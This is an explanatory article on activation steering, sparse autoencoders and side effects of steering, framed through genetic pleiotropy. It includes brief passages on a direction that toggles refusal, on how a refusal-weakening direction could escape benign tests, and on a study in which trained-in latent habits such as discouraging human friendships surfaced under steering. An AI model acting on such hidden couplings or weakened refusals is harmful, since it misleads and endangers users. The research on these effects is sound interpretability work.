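# Pleiotropic features and the limits of targeted activation steering

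## What are features, activation steering and pleiotropy?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state partway through its computation. The model's weights and the user's prompt stay the same. A well-chosen list can make the model's answers more concise or make it refuse more requests. The method takes little compute and works on existing models, but it usually changes other behaviours besides the intended one. In a typical case from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), steering a model to be more concise can also make it seem less expert.

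Geneticists call a gene pleiotropic when it affects more than one trait. A single internal feature of a language model may likewise affect many of the model's outputs, which raises the question of whether steering that feature can change only one of them.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which mostly move information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither of them replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues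 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the effect of one layer as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_(ℓ−1) is the vector arriving at layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is that vector after attention has added its part. Follow the sum back to the first layer and the residual stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that the earlier components have written. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

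Because each component's output is added to a running sum, it stays there unless a later component cancels it. So, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, any component's output can influence any later component. The same is true of a steering vector that an experimenter adds. Every later layer has access to the vector, and a component is unaffected by it only if its weights don't respond to it.

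### Features as directions

Single neurons are a poor unit for locating concepts inside a network, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

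Researchers have therefore turned to directions. A direction is a pattern across all the numbers in the vector, for example a small increase in the third number, a decrease twice as large in the fortieth, and so on. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction. If so, projecting the activations onto the direction (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products) measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept or function.

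The phrase "take to stand for" is deliberately cautious. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any geometric structure that plays this role, and regard the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Their counterexamples include features that interact nonlinearly. Even a direction that demonstrably works may be only part of how a model represents a concept. For example, researchers have found a single direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may well represent refusal in other places too.

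A vector of 1,000 numbers can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that models represent the extra features along directions that are nearly perpendicular. This works as long as few features are active at a time, though a reading taken along one feature's direction also picks up a little of neighbouring features.

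### Sparse autoencoders

If the features overlap and nobody knows in advance what they are, researchers need some way of finding them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a very long list of feature activations f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from that list:

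x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, and each d is a decoder direction, a fixed vector with the same number of entries as x. The number f₁ is the strength of feature 1 on this token. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the feature activations, and the second penalty drives most activations to zero. Nobody gives the SAE any concepts to look for. After training, people (or, increasingly, other language models) name each feature by inspecting the passages on which it is most active and guessing what they have in common.

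*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and Bricken and colleagues' work on a one-layer transformer established the approach. About eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

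The decomposition was incomplete. The rebuilt vectors left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. An SAE gives a partial list of what a model represents, and other training choices would have produced a somewhat different list.

### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

In its simplest form, steering is one addition:

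h′ = h + αd

The vector h is the residual stream at some layer, d is the steering direction and α is the dose. In a toy example with a stream of three numbers, let h = (2, −1, 0.5), d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 5. Then αd = (3, 4, 0) and h′ = (5, 3, 0.5). Steering raises the projection of the stream onto d from 0.4 to 5.4, an increase equal to the dose.

Suppose a later component with a different job responds to the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Steering raises its reading from −0.2 to 2.2. This effect is unintended, and it occurs because the component's direction overlaps with d, so the component receives 48% of the dose. A component that responds only to the third number, (0, 0, 1), reads 0.5 both before and after steering.

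Doses are hard to compare between papers. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, adds an SAE feature's decoder direction with α = 1 at only the last token of the text. Ong and colleagues add theirs at every token of the prompt and the answer, and multiply α by a factor that evens out the strength of steering across layers.

Duan traces activation steering to three papers from 2023. Turner and colleagues added a direction to the residual stream to bias it, which needed no optimisation. Panickssery and colleagues computed such directions from pairs of positive and negative examples. Zou and colleagues treated reading and altering activations as parts of a wider programme they called representation engineering.

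Clamping is a different operation from addition, though people often call both steering. Clamping an SAE feature means holding its activation at a chosen value, whatever value the text would otherwise produce. If the chosen value is 5, clamping adds 5d in a passage where the feature was at 0 and subtracts 3d in one where it was at 8. The same setting therefore strengthens the feature in some contexts and weakens it in others, and Duan chose addition to avoid these sign flips. Adding 5d in both passages changes the feature by the same amount, but leaves it at 5 in the first and 13 in the second.

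Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They had named the feature from passages where it was active, then intervened on passages where it was not. The effect still matched the name, which was a real finding because the name is based on when the feature turns on, while steering depends on how its decoder direction affects later layers.

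### Directions from contrasting prompts

Steering directions can also come from the difference-of-means method, which is simpler than using an SAE. The researcher picks a behaviour, writes one set of prompts that express it and another set that suppress it, then runs the model on both and records the residual stream at a chosen layer. The steering direction is the average for the first set minus the average for the second. If the concise prompts average (3, 1, 0) and the long-winded ones (1, 1, 2), the direction for concision is (2, 0, −2), which researchers usually rescale to length 1.

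Ong and colleagues built directions in this way for 67 behaviours and then checked whether each one changed the behaviour it was named for. In two of their three models 52 directions passed, and in the third 47 did. So between a fifth and a third of the behaviours did not respond reliably, even to directions built for them.

The two kinds of direction can go wrong in different ways. SAE features come from a search for patterns that recur across a large amount of text, and none of them may match the behaviour someone wants to change. A difference of means is computed from prompts chosen to differ in that behaviour, but it also captures whatever else separates the two sets. If the concise prompts also happen to be blunter, the direction will include bluntness. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at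 steering. Duan cites later work suggesting that how well SAEs steer depends heavily on which features are selected, so the gap may partly reflect poor choices of feature.

### Probes

A probe reads activations without changing them, unlike steering. Researchers train this simple classifier or regression on activations with known labels, for example the residual stream on 1,000 polite and 1,000 rude replies, so that it can estimate the labels of new activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector h plus a constant b. Training sets b and the weights w. The weights form a direction, which some researchers use for steering.

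A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about politeness, but not that the model uses that information when it writes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for deceptive reasoning. Researchers still have to intervene on the activations and see what changes to learn whether the probe has correctly flagged deception.

### Pleiotropy

The textbook example of pleiotropy is phenylketonuria, an inherited human disease caused by a defect in a single gene. The gene encodes an enzyme that processes the amino acid phenylalanine. Without a working enzyme, phenylalanine builds up in the body and causes symptoms that seem unrelated, ranging from lighter skin to mental disorders (Alzoubi, Desouki and Lercher, 2018, *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy*).

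Pleiotropy is common. Alzoubi and colleagues cite experiments in which disabling one gene altered, on average, 8% of the traits examined in yeast, 10% in a nematode worm and 3% in mice. In their own computer models of metabolism in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, they weakened each gene's function gradually instead of removing it all at once. For most of the genes that mattered to growth, the number of affected products rose as the damage got worse, typically in about a dozen steps. How pleiotropic such a gene is therefore depends on how severe the mutation is. Steering strength is likely to matter in the same way, so a feature that causes few side effects at low strength may cause more at high strength.

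By analogy with genetics, a feature is pleiotropic if changing it alters several behaviours. The term is not established in interpretability, where researchers write of "side effects", "cross-effects" or "collateral spread". *Optimizing genetic algorithm strategies for evolving networks* uses "pleiotropy" for a single server that performs several tasks, but it does not concern language models. "Pleiotropic" also does not mean "polysemantic". A polysemantic neuron mixes unrelated concepts, whereas a pleiotropic feature could represent one clear concept and still affect several behaviours.

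In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for code errors that can be seen as affecting several behaviours. It is active on misspelt variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs in more than one programming language, but not on a spelling mistake in English prose. When the researchers clamped the feature to a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output of code with a real bug as if the bug were not there. With a small addition to the prompt, it rewrote the code without the bug. These could count as three behaviours or as one, handling errors. Geneticists face the same difficulty in deciding what counts as a separate trait, and the number of behaviours a feature affects depends on how finely they are divided.

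One weakness of the comparison is that a gene is a physical stretch of DNA that exists whether or not anyone studies it, whereas an SAE feature is produced by a fitting procedure. A difference-of-means direction likewise depends on the prompts used to compute it. When one of these directions alters several behaviours, the cause may lie in the model, or the direction may be a blend of several things that a better method would have separated.

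A person steering a model wants specificity, meaning a change in the target behaviour and nothing else. A side effect can arise because the target behaviour itself changed (vertical pleiotropy) or through a path that bypasses it (horizontal pleiotropy). Geneticists have a statistical method, MR-Egger regression, for detecting horizontal pleiotropy across many genetic variants at once. In activation steering, the equation h′ = h + αd makes the steering direction accessible to every later layer, so side effects are possible but not guaranteed. Whether they occur depends on which later components respond to that direction and whether their responses affect the generated text.

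## In what ways can one feature affect many behaviours?

Steering a model to be more concise can also make it leave out caveats, break its answers into bullet points and sound blunt. These side effects may look alike in an evaluation, but they can have different causes, so a fix for one may not work for another.

### Three causes of a side effect

The caveats may disappear because the answers are shorter. This would be vertical pleiotropy, in which a second outcome changes because the first one changed. *HOPS*, a study of pleiotropy in human genetic variants, gives the example of LDL cholesterol and coronary artery disease. Variants that raise LDL also tend to raise the risk of the disease, probably because LDL itself causes it. If so, any variant that raises LDL should raise the risk, whichever gene it lies in. Likewise, if shortening answers makes caveats disappear, every steering direction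 that shortens answers should remove them.

The feature may affect length and layout by separate paths, which would be horizontal pleiotropy. Some later components might respond to the feature by shortening the answer and others by adding bullet points. The bullet points would then appear even if the answers stayed at their usual length.

The bluntness may come from a feature separate from the concision feature, which entered the steering direction through concise prompts that were also blunt. Geneticists face a similar problem with variants that sit close together on a chromosome. Chromosomes pass from parent to child in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, a pattern known as linkage disequilibrium. *PolarMorphism enables discovery of shared genetic variants across multiple traits* describes how a variant can seem to affect two traits because it lies near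 one variant that affects the first trait and another that affects the second. Geneticists call this spurious pleiotropy, since none of the three variants is pleiotropic.

Impure steering directions differ from genetic linkage in two ways. A linked variant may have no effect of its own, whereas an impure steering direction does make the model blunter, and the only mistake is attributing that bluntness to the concision feature. The effects are also easier to separate in steering, because a researcher who knows the unwanted feature can subtract it from the vector, while a geneticist has to find people who inherited one variant without the other.

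### A worked example

Let A be concision (the target behaviour), B the omission of caveats, C the use of bullet points and D bluntness, each scored on its own scale. One unit of the concision feature raises A by 1.0. Each point of A raises B by 0.6. The feature also raises C directly, by 0.3 per unit. The steering direction is impure, so each unit of dose brings along 0.2 units of a bluntness feature, and one unit of that feature raises D by 1.5. At dose 2 the changes are:

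- A: 2 × 1.0 = 2.0
- B: 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2
- C: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6
- D: 2 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.6

C and D change by the same amount, so a researcher can't tell the cause of a side effect from its size, but can find it with two further experiments. In one, the researcher applies the same steering but somehow holds A at its original value. In the other, the researcher removes the bluntness feature from the direction before steering.

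| Behaviour | Cause of the change | Steering at dose 2 | With A held fixed | With a purified direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, concision | intended | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B, omitted caveats | vertical pleiotropy | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C, bullet points | horizontal pleiotropy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D, bluntness | impure direction | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Purifying the direction can remove a side effect, but holding A fixed only helps diagnose one, because it also cancels the change the person wanted. If A causes B, no better direction will remove B while A still rises. The person has to break that link, perhaps by asking for caveats in the prompt, or accept that concise answers contain fewer of them.

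One side effect can have several causes at once. If the concision feature also raised B directly by 0.1 per unit, B would rise by 1.4 in total, but by only 0.2 if A were held fixed.

Holding a behaviour fixed is hard in a language model. Suppose steering shortens answers, and we compare only steered and unsteered answers of the same length. A steered answer that stayed long probably came from an unusual prompt, so the two groups would differ in more than the steering. Forcing every answer to a set length avoids this problem, but an instruction to write 200 words changes the prompt and may have side effects of its own. Steering can also affect later text indirectly. A model generates each token from the text so far, so a short, clipped opening may change the rest of the answer even if the steering stops after the first sentence.

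Whether a side effect counts as vertical or horizontal depends on which outcomes the researcher has listed. In phenylketonuria, a build-up of phenylalanine causes both lighter skin and mental disorders. If the researcher lists only those two traits, the pleiotropy is horizontal, because neither causes the other. If the list also includes the level of phenylalanine in the blood, both symptoms are vertical effects of it. A model's behaviours may likewise share an internal cause that nobody has measured.

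### A side effect that outlasts purification

An experiment with deliberately paired behaviours shows that impurity cannot explain every side effect of steering. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained language models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. After this training the models showed neither habit. The researchers then computed a steering direction for each character's first habit and added it to one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B. The first habit appeared in every answer, and the second appeared in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of answers for the three characters. The same kind of steering did not produce the second habit in a copy of the model that had not been trained on the documents.

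Simple overlap between the two directions does not fully explain why steering with the direction for the first habit also produces the second. Hahm and colleagues computed a direction for the second habit and subtracted the first direction's projection onto it. The second habit still appeared, in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. These are the highest rates from a search over many layers and doses, and the effect occurred only within limited ranges of both. The subtraction also removes only what a difference of means can capture, and the model may represent the second habit in other ways.

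Hahm and colleagues don't settle what the mechanism is. The idea behind their experiment is that strengthening one habit evokes the whole character, along with everything else the model associates with it. If so, both habits share a cause, and the pleiotropy is horizontal. It would be vertical if the model picked up the second habit from reading its own rubber-duck answers.

The couplings also appeared to form chains. The team added a second set of documents that paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. They then trained the model further on the rubber-duck style alone, and it recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had mentioned the style and whisky together. This experiment used further training, not steering. The result resembles a vertical chain, in which each behaviour brings on the next, but a blend of the two characters would produce the same result.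 Suppressing the discouragement of friendships and checking whether the whisky recommendations remain would help distinguish the two explanations.

### The local linear account

A little calculus puts all three causes into one formula. For each behaviour j, let g_j be its gradient at the layer where the steering takes place. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the residual stream, and each slope gives the change in the behaviour's score for a small increase in that number. Adding a direction d at dose α then changes behaviour j by about

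Δ_j ≈ α (g_j · d)

where the dot is the same multiply-and-add step as in a projection. The calculation is older than language-model steering. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used such a directional derivative to measure how sensitive a classifier's output is to a concept. Duan writes the same approximation for the features of a later layer and counts those that move by more than a set threshold. He offers it only as the motivation for his choice of predictors.

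The worked example uses a residual stream of three numbers. The concision feature is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the bluntness feature is (0, 0, 1). The impure direction d is the concision feature plus 0.2 times the bluntness feature, so d = (0.6, 0.8, 0.2).

| Behaviour | Gradient | Gradient · d | Change at dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.3, 0) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
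| D | (0.8, −0.6, 1.5) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

B's gradient is 0.6 times A's because B depends on this layer only through A. Any direction that raises A therefore raises B by 0.6 times as much. C's gradient points in a different direction, so some directions raise A without changing C. One is (0, 1, 0.4), which also leaves D unchanged. Some attempts to make steering more specific use the gradients to choose such a direction.

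Parallel gradients do not prove that the pleiotropy is vertical, because two behaviours that depend on one shared feature would also have them, even if neither behaviour affected the other. Telling the two cases apart requires an experiment that holds one behaviour fixed.

The formula also explains why side effects need not be mutual. Steering towards A changes B by g_B · d_A, while steering towards B changes A by g_A · d_B. These products involve four different vectors, so they can differ in size and even in sign. On Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, whereas steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Any measure of the similarity between d_A and d_B has the same value in both directions, so it must mispredict at least one of these effects.

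A steering direction can also have a component that does not affect the target behaviour. In the example, the impurity (0, 0, 0.2) adds nothing to A, so a researcher who measured only A would never notice it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors can vary widely in this way. They point out that, under the linear approximation, some directions should change none of a model's output scores, so a researcher could add any of them to a steering vector without visible effect. In two models and for five traits, including politeness and formality, they added random perpendicular directions to the steering vector. The average differences in the trait were 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally treat as negligible. This main test scored only the steered trait,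 so two vectors that make a model equally polite could still differ in their effects on, say, accuracy.

### Where the linear account breaks down

The gradient depends on the text the model is reading, so one direction can have different side effects on different prompts. It also gives only the local slope, so the approximation leaves out a curvature term that grows with the square of the dose. For example, a behaviour whose true change at dose α is 0.3α − 0.1α² rises by 0.2 at dose 1, is unchanged at dose 3, and falls by 1.0 at dose 5. Extrapolating from a small test dose would predict the wrong sign at dose 5.

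Curvature seems to be concentrated in a small part of the steering vector. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a model's behaviour curves along different components of vectors made from contrasting prompts in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. The sharpest components made up only 1–5% of a vector's squared length. Removing them barely changed the vector but typically cut the curvature along it to a quarter of its original value. Steering along the sharp components alone moved the behaviour the wrong way in 53–100% of cases, depending on the condition.

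For each direction, Ong and colleagues first found the range of steering doses over which the model still wrote sensible text. Within those ranges, the response departed only slightly from linear. The linear account is therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary steering, but a poor one to extreme interventions such as clamping a feature at ten times its highest observed value.

### Polysemanticity, superposition and polygenicity

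Three other terms also describe one thing related to many, and it is easy to confuse them with pleiotropy.

| Term | One | Many |
|---|---|---|
| Pleiotropy | feature (or gene) | behaviours (or traits) that it changes |
| Polysemanticity | unit, such as a neuron | unrelated kinds of input that it responds to |
| Superposition | activation space | features, more than the space has dimensions |
| Polygenicity | behaviour (or trait) | features (or genes) that contribute to it |

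Polysemanticity concerns which inputs activate a unit, while pleiotropy concerns the effects of changing it. A unit can have one property without the other. For example, a neuron that responds to four unrelated kinds of text might have almost no effect on the model's output. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes directions that discriminate between inputs from directions that steer outputs. A single direction may do both, such as one that tells singular subjects from plural ones and also changes the verb to match. Another direction may change the verb without telling the subjects apart.

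Better units for steering would help with polysemanticity but not necessarily with pleiotropy. Steering a neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text may well disturb both, and an SAE that separates the two lets the researcher steer one with less effect on the other. But further separation won't help if a single, well-separated feature affects both the length and the layout of an answer.

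Superposition causes side effects of its own, because neighbouring features overlap slightly. If a neighbouring feature has a dot product of 0.05 with the steering direction, steering with a coefficient of 2 shifts the activation along that feature by 0.1. One such shift is probably harmless, but steering may cause hundreds of them when many features share the same space.

Polygenicity makes pleiotropy hard to avoid. Suppose a model has 1,000 features and 67 behaviours, and each behaviour depends on 300 of the features. There are then 20,100 links between features and behaviours, so each feature affects about 20 behaviours on average. Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, make the same argument about genes. More than 1,000 places in the human genome each contribute about a millimetre to height, and probably 10,000 more contribute a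 fraction of a millimetre. Most complex traits seem to work like this. The genome is finite and there are many traits, so many genes must contribute to several of them. Even chemically simple traits, such as the level of urate in the blood, are polygenic, according to *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*.

### Universal or modular pleiotropy

Biologists have long disagreed about how many traits a gene affects. On the universal view, every gene affects every trait, at least slightly. On the modular view, genes with similar functions affect a limited group of related traits. If the universal view held for model features, steering any one of them would shift nearly every behaviour a little. If the modular view held, steering a feature for concision would shift a cluster of behaviours related to length and style but leave others, such as arithmetic, unchanged.

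The modular view currently has the better support, according to Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*. Most mutations affect a modest number of traits, and the links between genes and traits fall into clusters. In their four collections of human and mouse data, the links were always more clustered than in randomly rewired versions of the same networks. However, the strength of the clustering varied several-fold, and it was much weaker for inherited single-gene disorders than for common traits and diseases.

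In the omnigenic model, a gene can affect many traits without acting directly on each one. A few core genes act directly on a trait, while the large majority, called peripheral genes, affect it only by influencing the core genes. Genes regulate one another in dense networks, so a change to almost any gene active in the relevant cells can reach the core genes of several traits, which is called network pleiotropy. Each peripheral gene has a tiny effect, but there are so many that together they account for most of the inherited variation. Taken literally, the model implies nearly universal pleiotropy. However, *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* notes that real networks have modules, which largely confine the effects to particular pathways.

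A transformer looks like a good candidate for network pleiotropy because every later component can read what earlier ones have written to the residual stream. However, gene networks contain feedback loops, whereas information in a transformer moves only forwards through the layers and returns to earlier ones only through the text the model has already written.

In metabolic simulations by Alzoubi and colleagues, genes affected several products mostly because of the metabolic network, not because their enzymes catalysed several reactions. When an enzyme did catalyse several reactions, blocking only the most important one reproduced more than 97% of the gene's pleiotropy on average. Much of the pleiotropy came through a few shared molecules, such as ATP, which supplies energy to many otherwise unrelated reactions. When the researchers made such molecules freely available in the simulation,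 87% of the pleiotropic genes in yeast affected fewer products, as did 55% of those in *E. coli*. If language models have something comparable, it would be a feature that many later components use, and steering anything that disturbs that feature would have wide effects.

### One gene, different alleles

Different versions of the same gene, called alleles, can also affect different numbers of traits. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* notes that the original definition of pleiotropy concerns a single mutation, although geneticists often speak of a pleiotropic gene. In the simulations by Alzoubi and colleagues, worse damage to a gene usually affected more products, except in about 20% of the *E. coli* genes that mattered to growth and 8% of those in yeast. The usual pattern makes sense because an enzyme working at 80% of its normal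 rate may still supply enough for one product but too little for another.

In the linear account of steering, doubling the dose doubles each side effect but never creates a new one. The number of observed side effects still rises, because more of them become large enough to notice. In the enzyme case, by contrast, the milder mutation has no effect on some of the products that the harsher one reduces. A steered model could behave either way, and a rising count of side effects is not enough to tell which.

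Deleting a feature entirely is the equivalent of a gene knockout. Alzoubi and colleagues concluded that knockouts are usually a poor guide to milder mutations. By the same reasoning, the behaviours that change when a researcher deletes a feature may be a poor guide to the effects of adding a little of it.

### How the count depends on measurement

Estimates of pleiotropy vary widely with the choice of traits. In data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, one team reported signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the human genome. Earlier work by Barbitoff and colleagues on data from the same study put the figure at 5.4%. The later team counted traits as independent if they belonged to different broad domains, whereas Barbitoff and colleagues grouped correlated traits together.

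Definitions matter just as much for a single set of genes. In *The Effect of Developmental Pleiotropy on the Evolution of Insect Immune Genes*, Williams, Ngo and colleagues (2023) measured what share of the fruit fly's immune genes also have a role in development. The share was 43.8% with broad definitions of immune genes and development, and 39.7% when they left out genes that only help to build the immune system. It fell to 6.9% when they also restricted development to the growth of the embryo.

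Some effects are also visible only under certain conditions. *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy* discusses mutations that appear to affect very few traits in the conditions in which they evolved, but could affect more under other conditions. The paper calls these hidden effects latent pleiotropy. Similarly, if a steering direction weakened refusal, nobody would notice from testing it on prompts about cooking, which the model would not refuse anyway.

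Even a trait that researchers measure can change by too little to detect. The smallest side effect that Ong and colleagues could reliably detect with 96 prompts was 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale, and they treated any change that failed their significance test as zero. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving that limit would take about four times as many prompts. In the worked example, a researcher who could detect only changes of at least 1.0 would report one side effect at dose 2, the omitted caveats. With a limit of 0.5, the researcher would report three, or possibly four if they split bluntness into rudeness and a lack of greetings.

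Paaby and Gibson write that "a phenotype unmeasured is a phenotype uncounted". In their view, the dispute about whether pleiotropy is pervasive or restricted is really about whether very small effects matter. Measurement may never settle it. *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* points out that nobody can measure everything a mutation does, so no experiment can refute the claim that every mutation affects every trait.

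Researchers who steer language models can detect smaller effects than geneticists can, because they can run the same prompt with and without steering as many times as their budget allows. No one can do this with a person's genes. But the researchers still have to think of each behaviour, write a way to score it and include prompts on which it could appear.

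## Does a feature that represents one concept change only that concept?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured four concepts at once and found that steering with an SAE feature usually changed several of them, even though most of the features they examined encoded only one. For example, steering with a feature that is active only on scientific text might change the tense, tone or grammar of a model's writing as well as make it more scientific. Most studies of steering can't detect these side effects because they measure one concept at a time.

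### Four known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts present in ordinary text, so Mueller and colleagues used a set of grammar rules to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each had a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific.

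The team ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several types of SAE on the activations. A ReLU SAE uses the standard penalty on feature activations. A Top-K SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between pairs of sentences. In some runs, the team made science sentences more likely to be positive to see whether the SAEs would merge two concepts that usually appear together.

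To test how well the features could be read, they first used probes to predict each concept from the SAE's features and calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. For every type of SAE, most features helped to predict only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes improved as they were allowed to use more features, up to about ten.

Steering a feature may change several concepts even if the feature carries information about only one. To test this, the team chose one feature for each concept value, such as "science" or "past tense", by finding the feature that contributed most to a probe's reading of that value at the model's final layer. They then clamped each feature at five times its highest activation in the training data. The intended value rose, but many unrelated values also changed. The probes probably didn't cause these unrelated changes,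 since each scored no better than chance on the concepts it wasn't trained to detect.

In one sample, steering Gemma-2-2B towards science made its story more scientific but also sadder. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the model continued with an anecdote about buying pencils without steering, and with a story about a girl born with "a rare genetic disorder" when steered.

### Independence and selectivity

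Mueller and colleagues summarised the changes in two ratios. For a concept value i and the feature chosen for it,

selectivity = |change in i when steering feature i| ÷ sum of |change in j when steering feature i|, over all unrelated values j

independence = |change in i when steering feature i| ÷ sum of |change in i when steering feature j|, over all unrelated features j

The changes are in the log probabilities that the probes estimate. Both sums leave out other values of the same concept, because a sentence that becomes more scientific has to become less like news or fantasy.

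Here is an invented example with three values. Each row gives the sizes of the changes caused by steering one feature.

| Feature steered | Science | Past tense | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Past tense | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The science feature's selectivity, calculated from its row, is 2.0 ÷ (0.5 + 1.5) = 1.0. The independence of science, calculated from its column, is 2.0 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 2.0. Low selectivity corresponds to pleiotropy, and low independence is closer to polygenicity.

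The experiment measured mean selectivity across two models, three types of SAE and two levels of correlation in the training data. Eleven of the twelve means were between 0.25 and 0.33, and the other, for an SSAE on Pythia-70M, was 0.62. Mean independence ranged from 0.21 to 0.42. Training the SAEs on data in which science and positive sentiment were strongly correlated made little overall difference to these results.

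A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unrelated values together moved four times as far as the target. The four concepts have eleven values between them, so this total covers seven to nine unrelated values. With eight, the average unrelated value moved half as far as the target, which is still a large side effect for a feature that seemed to encode one concept.

The denominator also grows with the number of concepts measured. If a feature moves every unrelated value by a tenth as much as its target, its selectivity with eight unrelated values is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. On the 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues used, with 66 of them unrelated, its selectivity would be 1 ÷ 6.6, or about 0.15. The score would be about eight times lower only because the researchers had measured more concepts. Dividing by the average side effect instead of the sum would give 10 in both cases. Without such a correction,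 selectivity scores from different studies are not comparable.

Log probabilities may also make the features look less selective than they are. A value that starts at a probability of 25% can gain at most 1.4 in log probability, by reaching 100%, while an unrelated value that falls from 50% to 1% loses 3.9. A feature could therefore raise its target to 100% and still get a poor selectivity score.

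Under the linear account, the dose doesn't change the ratio between the intended effect and the side effects, so the high dose isn't another explanation. A lower dose would improve selectivity only if the side effects grew faster with dose than the intended effect did.

The scores also don't distinguish vertical from horizontal pleiotropy, because either would lower selectivity by the same amount. Pythia and Gemma learned from ordinary text, in which scientific writing may well use the passive more than fantasy does. Steering towards science could therefore make the passive more likely because the text has become scientific (vertical pleiotropy). The feature could also affect voice directly (horizontal pleiotropy).

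### Effects that add up without being selective

Mueller and colleagues then steered with two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. They call two features disjoint if the two agree:

change from steering both = change from steering i + change from steering j

For the science and positive-sentiment features, the sum predicted 93% to 100% of the variation in the results (R² of 0.93 to 1.00).

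Disjoint features can still have poor selectivity. Two features are disjoint if the effect of steering one doesn't depend on whether the other is also being steered, and each can affect any number of concepts. In the invented table, the science feature changes positive sentiment by 1.5 and the positive-sentiment feature changes it by 2.0. If both changes are increases and the features are disjoint, adding them correctly predicts that steering both raises positive sentiment by 3.5, even though 1.5 of that is a side effect of the science feature.

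Mueller and colleagues take the result as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces, meaning separate sets of directions in the activations. The local linear account is a simpler explanation. If a concept has gradient g, steering with directions d₁ and d₂ changes it by g · (d₁ + d₂) = g · d₁ + g · d₂, so the effects add even if the directions overlap heavily. The high R² values therefore show that the probes' readings responded almost linearly at these doses, which helps predict the effects of combining features, but they are weaker evidence that the features are separate.

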